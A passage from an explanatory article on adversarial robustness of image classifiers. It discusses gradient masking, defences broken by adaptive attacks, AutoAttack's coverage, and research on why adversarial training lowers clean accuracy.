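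Very small scores can also make an attack fail against a weak defence. A network by Jin and Rinard had scores so close to zero that it never gave any class a probability above 51%, so the loss hardly changed from one attack step to the next. Its accuracy under the cross-entropy attack was 52.33%, higher than that of the standard PGD-trained network. Rescaling the scores to a fixed range reduced this to about 18%. Adding random noise to the scores at each step, which makes the attack try more wrong classes, reduced it to 7.54%. RobustBench lists the defence at 1.35% under AutoAttack, with 90.84% clean accuracy.

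Schwinn and colleagues identified these two networks and two others as having irregular scores or gradients. The remaining 15 lost only 0.1 to 4.2 points when the attack switched from cross-entropy to the improved loss. This kind of masking therefore didn't explain the results of most adversarially trained networks.

### The defences that Athalye and colleagues broke

Other defences mask gradients through their design. JPEG compression rounds values, so a tiny change to a pixel has either no effect or a sudden one. Randomly resizing and padding the image gives a different gradient on every run. Some defences use a generative model to replace the image with a similar one that looks more like the training data. This requires a long computation, in which gradients can vanish or explode.

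Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference and found that seven relied on effects like these. They broke six completely, leaving each with less than 10% accuracy. These six were:

- a coarse encoding of pixel values
- a set of image transformations that included JPEG compression
- random resizing and padding
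- random removal of activations inside the network
- PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean the image
- a detector based on the geometry of the network's features.

They only partly broke the seventh, Defense-GAN. The other two defences used adversarial training. One was the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept about 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

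They adapted their attacks to the cause of the masking. For rounding and similar steps, they computed gradients using a smooth approximation of the defence, as the later attack on MeanSparse did. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many runs. If four runs give a pixel gradients of +3, −1, +2 and −2, a single run could lead the attacker to brighten or darken the pixel, but the average is +0.5, so brightening it helps the attack on average.

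This is why Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks. Researchers developed the standard attacks and their settings against earlier defences, so there is no reason to expect them to work well against a new one. They also argue that the attacker should know how the defence works, since its designers can't expect to keep the method secret, though the defence may still draw new random numbers for each image. They consider testing against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence a bare minimum that gives little evidence about future attacks.

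### Random targets among 1,000 classes

A targeted attack can fail even with good gradients because the permitted perturbations cannot reach its target class. This is more likely when the target is chosen at random from many classes. Suppose the permitted perturbations can move an ImageNet picture into ten of its 999 wrong classes. An untargeted attack needs to find only one of the ten, while a random target is one of them 1% of the time. On CIFAR-10, which has nine wrong classes, a random target would be reachable 11% of the time if only one class were reachable.

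Xie and colleagues reduced this problem by counting any wrong answer as an error, but the choice of target still mattered a great deal. *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2020) reports that the denoising network had 42.60% accuracy under targeted PGD and 12.50% under untargeted PGD. Even when the true class only had to be among the network's five highest scores, accuracy under the untargeted attack was only 27.15%.

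Untargeted attacks tend to pursue whichever wrong class looks most promising at the moment. Schwinn and colleagues found that successful attacks on CIFAR-10 mostly swapped a few pairs of classes, such as cats with dogs, cars with trucks, and planes with ships, which often have similar backgrounds. If an attack can't reach the class it is pursuing, it may never try the others. Attacking every wrong class in turn avoids this, but takes 9 runs per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet.

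### What AutoAttack covers and what it misses

AutoAttack combines four attacks that tend to fail for different reasons:

- **APGD-CE** is PGD with the cross-entropy loss and an automatic step size.
- **APGD-T** aims at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.
- **FAB-T** looks for the smallest perturbation that moves the image across a class boundary, then checks whether it fits the budget.
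- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It changes randomly chosen square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help.

The loss in APGD-T divides one gap between scores by another, which prevents the scaling trick described above. In the basic version, if the true class scores 10 and the next two classes score 7 and 4, the loss depends on (10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = 0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change this ratio. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

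AutoAttack is still a fixed set of attacks, and a defence can defeat all of them without being robust. RobustBench therefore marks evaluations that may be unreliable and lists the best known robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack figure. Besides MeanSparse and k-Winners-Take-All, the clearest case is a defence that adds a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation, to an adversarially trained network. The original network scores 66.58% under AutoAttack and the modified one 71.28%, an apparent gain of 4.7 points. But the modified network's accuracy drops to 64.20% when the evaluation adds perturbed images computed on the original network. AutoAttack had failed to find these images even though they were within the perturbation budget.

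For ordinary adversarially trained networks, the AutoAttack figures have been much more stable. The original evaluation of 11 leaderboard entries added a further strong attack that tries many targets, which lowered accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.13 points. The resulting figures are still upper bounds on robust accuracy.

Four other defences on the leaderboard, including those of Mustafa and colleagues and of Jin and Rinard, have between 89% and 94% clean accuracy but at most 1.35% under AutoAttack. All date from 2019 and 2020, when PGD-trained networks were typically a few points less accurate on clean images. The small loss of clean accuracy was no advantage, because these defences gave almost no protection against attack.

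### Evidence that PGD training gives real resistance

If a network resists PGD only because it masks its gradients, an attack that doesn't use those gradients should do better than PGD. Dong and colleagues ran 11 attacks on each of eight CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255, which allows this comparison. The table shows percent accuracy for six of the models under four of the attacks.

| Model | Clean | One-step | Iterative | Transfer | NATTACK |
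|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.6 | 21.6 | 0.0 | 70.3 | 0.0 |
| PGD training | 87.3 | 56.0 | 48.3 | 70.2 | 48.6 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 72.2 | 55.8 |
| Diverse ensemble (ADP) | 94.1 | 56.0 | 12.2 | 71.4 | 2.4 |
| Random noise (RSE) | 86.1 | 29.0 | 23.5 | 60.0 | 48.6 |
| JPEG compression | 80.9 | 31.2 | 3.2 | 58.9 | 0.0 |

The one-step and iterative attacks use the model's gradients. NATTACK uses only the output probabilities, making up to 20,000 queries to find where around the image a random sample is likely to fool the model. The transfer attack uses perturbed images computed on another network. That network was TRADES, except when TRADES was the target, in which case it was the PGD-trained network.

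The PGD-trained network scores almost the same under the iterative attack (48.3%) and NATTACK (48.6%), although the two search very differently. This is good evidence that its gradients guide attacks reliably and that much of its resistance is real. TRADES also loses only one more point to NATTACK than to the iterative attack. AutoAttack later lowered the PGD-trained network's score to 44.04%, so the earlier attacks had missed a few adversarial images.

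ADP, an ensemble trained so that its members make different mistakes, ties with the PGD-trained network at 56.0% accuracy under the one-step attack, and its clean accuracy is almost 7 points higher. The iterative attack reduces ADP's accuracy to 12.2%, and NATTACK reduces it to 2.4%. An evaluation with only the one-step attack would have made ADP look as resistant as the PGD-trained network, with much less clean error.

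Failed gradient-free attacks can also be misleading. RSE adds random noise inside the network and averages several predictions. Two weaker query-based attacks left it with about 79% accuracy, compared with 61% to 66% for the PGD-trained network. Under NATTACK, both had 48.6% accuracy, but RSE fell to 23.5% under the iterative attack with averaged gradients. Dong and colleagues think the random outputs interfere with the estimates that query-based attacks rely on.

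The transfer attack is almost useless for comparing these models. It leaves the ordinary network with 70.3% accuracy and the PGD-trained network with 70.2%, although the ordinary network has no resistance to a white-box attacker.

On ImageNet, the denoising network of Xie and colleagues was the most accurate of eight models under untargeted white-box attacks. Dong and colleagues attribute this to PGD training, which the best CIFAR-10 models also used. This result only ranks the network above seven weaker models, though. It does resist attacks at smaller budgets, but in the other untargeted tests it kept very little accuracy at 16/255, the budget it was trained for.

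Schwinn and colleagues provide another sign that attacks on adversarially trained networks don't fail by luck. They attacked 17 of their networks separately, and the networks kept about 56% accuracy on average. If the networks' errors were independent, fewer than one of the 10,000 test images would be expected to survive on all 17, but 3,319 did. Every network misclassified another 2,471. Planes, cars, horses, ships and trucks often survived, while birds, cats, deer and dogs mostly did not. Whether an attack succeeds therefore depends heavily on the image, which fits the earlier point that weaker models may classify mainly the easy images correctly under attack.

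### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how these checks work in practice on a recent defence. The researchers trained image classifiers by trial and error. Half of the time, the network sampled a class from its own predicted probabilities. The other half, it picked from all classes with equal probability, to encourage exploration. It received a reward of 1 if the class was right. Training took 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 100 for ordinary training.

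On CIFAR-10, this raised a six-layer network's accuracy under 250 steps of PGD from 5.00% to 55.77%, while clean accuracy fell only from 90.74% to 88.50%. The result is suspicious even without further tests. The attack was allowed an L2 norm of 7.0, enough to change every colour value by about 32/255, which is four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. The best networks on RobustBench reach about 74% accuracy under attack at the usual limit, and they need elaborate adversarial training to do so, while this network had no adversarial training.

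The advantage almost disappeared under other attacks. APGD-CE left the ordinary network with 15.42% accuracy and the reinforcement-learned one with 16.71%. With Square Attack, the figures were 11.6% and 11.96%. Zou and colleagues present the Square Attack figures as the result of a gradient-free test. But accuracy never rises from one AutoAttack component to the next, which suggests that each attack ran only on the images still classified correctly after the previous ones, so these figures may describe all four attacks together. Either way, the two networks differ by less than half a percentage point. An ordinary network scores zero on RobustBench, so these tests probably used a smaller budget, and the networks' accuracies are comparable only within each attack.

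In the transfer test, perturbed images computed on the ordinary network reduced the reinforcement-learned network to 8.29% accuracy, while images computed on the reinforcement-learned network left it at 48.84%. Many adversarial images therefore existed, but PGD often failed to find them using the reinforcement-learned network's own gradients. During PGD, the ordinary network's gradients pointed in similar directions from one step to the next, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). For the reinforcement-learned network, the similarity was about −0.2, so successive steps partly cancelled each other.

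Zou and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning alone disrupts the search for adversarial images without removing them, and they recommend combining it with adversarial training. The combination kept 32.41% accuracy at the end of the AutoAttack tests, compared with 19.55% for adversarial training alone. Against images transferred from the ordinary network, it kept 30.88%, compared with 9.53%. The gain held under attacks that don't need the network's own gradients. However, both versions trained on one-step attacks, a weak basis for adversarial training, so the comparison doesn't show an advantage over full PGD training.

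### Attacks outside the trained perturbation set

Even a correct robust accuracy figure applies only to the perturbations in the threat model. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack outside the stated limits can be useful research but doesn't break the defence, because the defence's claims don't cover it. How far the resistance extends still matters to anyone deciding whether to use the network.

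Resistance does extend to some related perturbations. Dong and colleagues found that networks trained with a limit on each pixel also resisted attacks with a limit on the overall length of the perturbation. Resistance also seems to weaken gradually when the per-pixel limit is somewhat larger. In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022) attacked the denoising network of Xie and colleagues with images computed on four undefended networks. Their method looks for adversarial images that still work after a further perturbation chosen to undo them, because such images depend less on the details of one network.

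The attack succeeded on 44.4% of images at the training budget of 16/255 and 50.7% at 20/255. These figures may include many ordinary errors, since Qin and colleagues count any wrong prediction as an untargeted success, and the denoising network misclassifies 34.7% of clean images. If its clean error was similar on their 1,000 images, the attack changed about 15% of the correct answers at the smaller budget and 25% at the larger one. The network still classified about half the images correctly beyond its training budget, but this is weak evidence of resistance because white-box attacks cause far more errors even at 16/255.

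Some attacks need no network. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense*, added textures from computer graphics to ImageNet pictures, using the same kind of pattern whatever the picture showed. At a budget of about 12/255, four undefended networks misclassified between 35% and 63% of the altered pictures, including clean errors. Smoothing the images with Gaussian, median or bilateral filters didn't help on ImageNet, although bilateral filters and a denoising autoencoder did on CIFAR-10.

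We can infer little from those results about PGD-trained networks or filters inside a network, because the attacked models had neither PGD training nor internal filters. This noise is within the perturbation limit for a network trained at 16/255, so that network's robust accuracy already accounts for it. The same noise would exceed the limit for a CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255.

The style attack of Xu and colleagues differs much more from the perturbations used in training. It changes features such as colours and the sharpness of outlines, with no fixed limit on how much each pixel can change. An encoder made from the early layers of an image classifier turns the picture into feature maps. The attacker can scale each channel's mean and spread separately, each by a factor between about 0.67 and 1.5, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture.

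For example, suppose a channel has values of 2, 4 and 6 at three positions. Multiplying the mean by 1.5 and the spread by 0.75 gives 4.5, 6 and 7.5. The values still rise in the same order, so the picture's content should stay roughly the same while its style changes. The attack uses gradients to find the factors that make the classifier fail.

This attack reduced the ImageNet accuracy of Xie and colleagues' feature-denoising network to 1.25%. Xu and colleagues list two clean accuracies for the network, 61.25% and 51.25%, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but the attack clearly removed nearly all correct answers. The decoder itself did not cause the drop, because accuracy didn't fall when the decoder rebuilt the pictures without changing their style.

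The CIFAR-10 networks did little better. Accuracy fell from 77.84% to 7.05% for a PGD-trained network and from 84.97% to 8.64% for TRADES, although the same networks were 41.43% and 54.02% accurate under a PGD attack.

The altered pictures looked fairly natural. When people saw an original next to a version made to fool an undefended network, they chose the altered one as more realistic 41.9% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. For attacks on the denoising network, they preferred the PGD images to the style images by 60% to 40%, but the style attack succeeded 88% of the time and PGD only 58%.

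Training on one kind of change gave only limited protection against others. In a preliminary experiment by Xu and colleagues, PGD training reduced the success of PGD by 55% and of an attack on colour and texture by 22%, but didn't help against the style attack. Training on the style attack reduced that attack's success by 27% and gave no protection against PGD.

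## Why worst-case training raises clean error

PGD training stops a network from using patterns that an attacker can reverse. If some of those patterns also help to classify ordinary images, the network's clean accuracy falls. Limited model capacity lowers it further, but even the wide network of Mądry and colleagues lost 7.9 points, so there must be other causes.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

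Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a small mathematical model of this loss. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of features:

x₁ = y with probability 0.95, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} = independent draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1

The strong feature x₁ agrees with the label 95% of the time. If there are d = 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03, each weak feature alone has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained to minimize clean error will therefore rely on the weak features.

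Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. If the label is +1, the attacker subtracts 0.06 from each weak feature, and their mean drops from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak features now look exactly as they would for an input labelled −1, and the sign of their average matches the label about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.94 and keeps its sign.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can escape this conflict. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, and the strong feature is right with probability p, then

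robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

The proof compares two groups of inputs. In the first, the label is +1 and the weak features correctly point to +1, but the strong feature is −1. In the second, the label is −1 and the strong feature is correctly −1, but an attacker has shifted the weak features to point to +1. The inputs in both groups have the same distribution, so any classifier outputs +1 equally often on both, although their labels are opposite.

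The strong feature is wrong on 5% of clean inputs. A classifier with 1% clean error can misclassify at most a fifth of these, so it must follow the weak features on the other four fifths. It therefore correctly classifies at most a fifth of the attacked inputs whose strong feature is correct. These make up 95% of attacked inputs, so they contribute at most 19 percentage points to accuracy under attack. On the other 5%, every feature points to the wrong class, and getting some of them right would use up part of the 1% clean error for a much smaller gain.

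A classifier that uses only the strong feature has a clean error of 5% and an attack success rate of 0, compared with 0.1% and nearly 100% for the classifier that averages the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues show that adversarial training of a linear classifier leads to the strong-feature solution. A weight w on a weak feature raises the correct answer's score by 0.03w on average, but the attacker can lower it by 0.06w, so the best weight under attack is zero. More data would not help, because the theorem already assumes full knowledge of the distribution.

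The same pattern appears in a linear classifier that tells handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by the perturbation budget. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did. Adding weaker pixels then raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, as the theoretical model predicts.

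### The effect of the number of training images

Adversarial training sometimes improves accuracy on clean images, which should never happen if clean error rises because training discards useful features. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of different sizes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a simplified ImageNet with a few broad classes such as dogs and birds. With few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As the number of images grew, the benefit shrank, and adversarial training eventually lowered clean accuracy.

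One explanation for the benefit of adversarial training on small datasets is that it acts as data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training images. A network trained on few examples tends to pick up accidental patterns, and adversarial training rules out those that small perturbations can change. With enough examples, ordinary training can separate useful weak patterns from accidental ones, and ruling out both does more harm than good.

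This need not contradict the waterbird experiments of Clarysse and colleagues, in which adversarial training did harm precisely when data was scarce, because their attacks removed information about the bird itself. Tsipras and colleagues expect a benefit only if a good classifier should ignore the perturbations anyway, which is more plausible for small changes to the pixels of a digit.

Ordinary training on the full CIFAR-10 training set gave 92.20% clean accuracy, and clean accuracy fell steadily as the budget grew. Each network was attacked at the same budget used in its training. The table also includes networks trained on equal numbers of clean and perturbed images.

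| Budget | Clean, all perturbed | Under attack, all perturbed | Clean, half perturbed | Under attack, half perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 90.13% | 69.10% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 88.27% | 55.60% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 84.72% | 37.56% |

On MNIST, adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 0.1 did not reduce clean accuracy, which was 99.36% with the training and 99.31% without. With a budget of 0.3, it fell to 97.37%. This fits the idea of a threshold below which clean accuracy doesn't suffer, since the dark and light pixels in the strokes still provide plenty of evidence after a change of 0.1.

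### Robust and non-robust features in photographs

A linear model with made-up features can't show that photographs contain similar ones. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the two kinds of features in real images.

Here, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker changes each image by δ, within a fixed budget, to make y · f(x + δ) as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the strong feature has an average of 0.90 on clean inputs and 0.84 under attack, so it is robust. A weak feature falls from 0.03 to −0.03, so it is useful but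 non-robust.

In their experiments, Ilyas and colleagues limited the overall length of the perturbation (the ℓ2 norm) instead of the change to each pixel. Their CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5, spread evenly over an image, would change each colour value by only about 2.3/255. Their accuracies are therefore not comparable with those measured under a limit of 8/255 per pixel.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" uses an adversarially trained network to build a dataset with mostly robust features. For each training image, such as a frog, it takes another training image at random, such as a truck. It changes the truck's pixels over 1,000 steps until the network's last hidden layer has nearly the same activations as for the frog, then labels the result "frog". The features that the robust network uses now match the label. Other features mostly keep their values from the random starting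 image, which are unrelated to the label.

They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they built a second dataset the same way, but with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

| Training images | Training method | Clean | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
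| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Built with the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Built with the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under attack from 4.5% to 48.2% at the smaller budget. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps did not lower it further, so the resistance is probably real, though still far below that of full adversarial training. Under attack, the new network was more accurate on altered test images (62.5%) than on the original ones (48.3%), which suggests that part of the shortfall comes from differences between altered and real images.

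The second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify photographs. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image, within a budget of 0.5, until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the whole new dataset looks mislabelled. For example, a picture that plainly shows a dog might be labelled "cat". The only consistent link between picture and label is in the perturbation.

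In one version, they chose the wrong class at random. A new network trained on these images classified 63.3% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In the other version, they shifted every class to the next one on the list. The features a person sees in the picture then reliably predict a wrong label, so a network that learned from those visible features should do worse than guessing on real test images. The new network still got 43.7% right. On the simplified ImageNet, the accuracies were 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with shifted ones.

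A control experiment strengthened this result by computing the perturbations for the shifted version on an adversarially trained network. The new network trained on these images reached only 5.8% accuracy on the original test set. It had learned the shifted labels from the visible contents, and matched them on 65.5% of test images. The perturbations computed on an ordinary network must therefore contain patterns that predict the class in unaltered photographs, while those computed on a robust network mostly do not.

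These are the patterns that PGD training makes a network give up, and for some photographs the remaining evidence is too weak.

### How a budget shifts the weights

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a feature is either safe or useless. Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a model in which the shift is gradual. The two classes are normal distributions with opposite means, and the best ordinary classifier gives each feature a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance. With an ℓ2 budget, the robust solution keeps the means but replaces each variance s with a larger one:

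s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where 1/λ depends on the budget and is small for a small budget.

Suppose feature A has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, while feature B has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. They are equally informative because each mean is one standard deviation from zero. The ordinary classifier gives B ten times the weight of A, since B's values are so small. Using both features, it reaches 92% clean accuracy, but a perturbation of length 0.2 reduces its accuracy to about 50%.

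If 1/λ is 0.1, the robust variances are about 1.19 and 0.14, and B's weight falls from ten times A's to slightly less than A's. Clean accuracy drops to 86%, while accuracy under the same attack rises to 79%. B was as good a clue as A, but its values differ so little between classes that the attacker can easily shift them from one class's range to the other's.

### Objections to the dataset experiments

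Ilyas and colleagues built their datasets with trained networks, so the results might reveal more about those networks than about photographs. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* argues that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even without the perturbations. On this reading, the second network learns from the first through the labels, a process known as distillation.

Ilyas and colleagues reply that the experiments also work when the two networks have different designs, so the second can't just be copying the first one's weights. They hypothesize that it acquires the first network's features instead. Perturbations without useful features could not have produced a useful network.

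The reply is convincing on the main point, because the final test used unaltered photographs with human labels, which a quirk of one network would not predict. But the experiments don't establish how much an ordinary network relies on non-robust features when better ones are available, or how much losing non-robust features raises clean error. The clean accuracies from the constructed datasets can't settle this, because the method of construction clearly has a large effect of its own. Training on the robust version lowered clean accuracy by 9.9 points, but training on the control version lowered it by 7.6, although the control was meant to keep the features an ordinary network uses. When Ilyas and colleagues started from random noise instead of other photographs, the robust version gave 84.1% and the control only 45.6%.

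Two other responses narrow the claim. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial images that do not fool other networks and from which a new network can't learn anything useful. Some adversarial images therefore exploit faults in a network rather than useful features, and removing those faults need not reduce clean accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that useful non-robust features are one source of vulnerability. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that the version with random labels leaks a small amount of information from robust features. The version with shifted labels avoids this problem because its robust features point to the wrong class.

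Adversarial training doesn't necessarily lower clean accuracy when the data has non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which ordinary training uses a fragile feature even though the other feature is enough for perfect accuracy. Adversarial training removes this vulnerability without lowering clean accuracy. The loss in Tsipras and colleagues' model depends on the strong feature being wrong 5% of the time.

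### Excess margin

Clean error can also rise because training moves the decision boundary further than the budget requires, giving one class space that belongs to another. An image's margin is its distance from the boundary, and at a budget of 8/255, a margin just above 8/255 is enough. In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that adversarial training increases the margin along certain adversarial directions by more than is warranted, which lowers accuracy.

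A small example shows how worst-case training can raise clean error. Suppose five cats lie at position 0 on a line and one unusual dog lies at 2.5, and an attacker can move any of them by 1. Any boundary between 1 and 1.5 would classify all six correctly, even under attack. Suppose also that the model gives an animal at position x a probability of 1/(1 + e^(x − b)) of being a cat, and that training can change only the boundary b.

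Ordinary training places the boundary at about 2.3, where the total loss is lowest, and classifies all six clean images correctly. Training on the worst-case positions moves the boundary to about 2.7. The attack makes the model less certain about all five cats, so moving the boundary away from them lowers their total loss by more than it raises the dog's. The cats now have a margin of 2.7 when they needed only 1, and the clean dog image is misclassified. A model that could also make its probabilities change more sharply near the boundary would avoid this error, so the error depends on the model's limits and the choice of loss.

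*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports the same excess margin and adds that it makes natural images of one class overlap heavily with adversarial images of another. The paper concludes that excess margin "partly contributes" to the trade-off. "Partly" is appropriate, because excess margin in some directions doesn't rule out that useful features are also lost.

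### Hard training images

Some training images are unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled, and a network may be able to fit them only by memorising them. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how such images affect adversarial training, measuring an image's difficulty by how often a network misclassified it during training.

An attack lowers the probability of the true class more for hard images than for easy ones. For instance, if a network gives the true class a probability of 73% for a hard image and 98% for an easy one, an attack that lowers the underlying score by 2 reduces these to 27% and 88%. The hard image then dominates the loss, so training mostly adjusts the network to fit that image.

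Lee and colleagues then trained networks on only the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 images. With ordinary training, the hard images gave 77.6% clean accuracy and the easy ones 78.5%. With PGD training, the easy images gave 61.6% clean accuracy and 39.6% under attack, but the hard ones gave only 19.9% and 8.7%. The hard images evidently contain plenty of information about their classes, but little of it remains useful under attack, which fits well with the account based on non-robust features.

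In another test, PGD-trained networks reached up to 100% accuracy under attack on the 5,000 hardest images if the training set included them, and 0% if it did not. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign of memorisation. However, they selected these images because networks repeatedly misclassified them, which partly explains the poor results without training on them.

They also offer a theoretical model, in which hard images have no robust feature. Instead, they have a "memorisation feature" that acts as robust in training and as non-robust on new images. One theorem says that adding hard images to the training set lowers both clean and robust accuracy on new normal images. Its assumptions are questionable:

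- The theorem needs the classifier to add a non-zero constant b to its score. New normal images have no memorisation feature, so hard images affect them only by shrinking the weight on the robust feature. If b is zero, a smaller positive weight never changes the sign of the score, and accuracy stays the same. The two classes are mirror images of each other in this model, so training has no obvious reason to choose any other value of b.
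- The derivation assumes that no input has a length greater than 1, but the features have normal distributions with a variance of 1, which regularly produce longer inputs.
- The change in the memorisation feature between training and testing is an assumption, so the model can't explain why it occurs.

The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorems. Removing the 10,000 hardest images from the full training set raised accuracy under attack from 51.8% to 53.4%, but lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%. Boundary error fell by 4.1 points, but 2.5 of those points became clean errors. So hard images reduce clean error in PGD training, and memorising them mainly reduces robustness. Giving the 5,000 hardest images random labels also lowered clean accuracy, but hardly changed accuracy under attack.

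### Evidence that would separate the explanations

If clean error comes from giving up non-robust features, regaining clean accuracy should lower robust accuracy, but if it comes from excess margin, moving the boundary back should lower clean error without that loss. Existing results are mixed. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Tsipras and colleagues at 8/255, training on half clean images raised clean accuracy by 5.2 points and lowered accuracy under attack by 4.4 points, which looks like a real trade-off. But in the CROWN-IBP comparison at the same budget, including the clean loss raised clean accuracy with almost no loss of accuracy under PGD. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli likewise report a notable gain in clean accuracy without a loss of robustness from a method designed to reduce excess margin.

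A more direct comparison would use the individual test images that an ordinary network classifies correctly and a PGD-trained one does not. If lost features are responsible, networks trained on the mislabelled datasets of Ilyas and colleagues should do unusually well on these images, because those networks had little besides such features to learn from. If excess margin is responsible, images of the class that the PGD-trained network wrongly predicts should have margins well beyond the perturbation budget in the direction of the misclassified images.

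Varying the size of the training set provides another test. Errors from accidental patterns or memorisation should become rarer as data grows, whereas errors from a loss of useful features should remain. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy only when there was enough data, which is evidence against a shortage of images being the main cause. Their largest training sets were the standard ones, though, so the loss might still shrink with many times more images.

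## Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, no amount of data removes the conflict between clean and robust accuracy, because the conflict lies in the distribution itself. To conclude that the trade-off is equally unavoidable for photographs, one needs three premises:

1. Accurate classification requires features that the attacker can reverse.
2. Photographs have this structure at the perturbation budgets that researchers use.
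3. No other classifier is both accurate and robust.

The first premise is true in the model, where the only robust feature is wrong 5% of the time. The evidence for photographs is weaker, because the mislabelled datasets of Ilyas and colleagues show that a network can classify photographs using reversible features, but not that it needs them.

The usual argument against the third premise is that people appear to classify images robustly. Nakkiran (2019) uses this argument in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* to reject the idea that robust classifiers don't exist. Human vision is good evidence that a robust classifier can be about as accurate as a person. It doesn't establish that a robust classifier could match an ordinary network on images that people find ambiguous, because the network may classify those images using patterns that people can't see.

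### The distance between classes

If two images of different classes were within twice the perturbation budget of each other, an attacker could make them identical. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked for this in four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (which has a few broad classes). They measured the distance from each training or test image to the nearest training image with a different label, defining distance as the largest difference in any one colour value on a scale from 0 to 1.

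| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

Every distance is more than twice the budget, once one leaves out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

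Yang and colleagues then proved that if all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate under every perturbation up to r. This classifier gives each input the class of the nearest possible image. Suppose a cat image is 0.212 from the nearest image of any other class, and an attacker moves it by 0.031. The altered image is at most 0.031 from a cat image and at least 0.181 from any image of another class, so the classifier still labels it "cat". Zhang and colleagues' striped line doesn't meet the condition because its strips touch.

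This classifier requires every possible cat, but a training set contains only some of them. A new cat may be closer to a dog in the training set than to any cat in it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured datasets and not the full distribution, but still expect high accuracy and robustness to be possible on the test sets, because close pairs from different classes are too rare to appear there.

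They also reply to Tsipras and colleagues, whose theorem requires overlapping classes and a budget at least twice the mean of the weak features. They argue that real images are separated, so the trade-off isn't intrinsic. But the separation test is too easy to pass. If we drew 50,000 inputs from the model of Tsipras and colleagues, with 10,000 weak features and a budget of 0.06, even the closest pair with different labels would differ by more than 4 in some feature, about 70 times the budget. The sample would look well separated, although no classifier for that distribution is both accurate and robust. The measurements therefore can't rule out the second premise.

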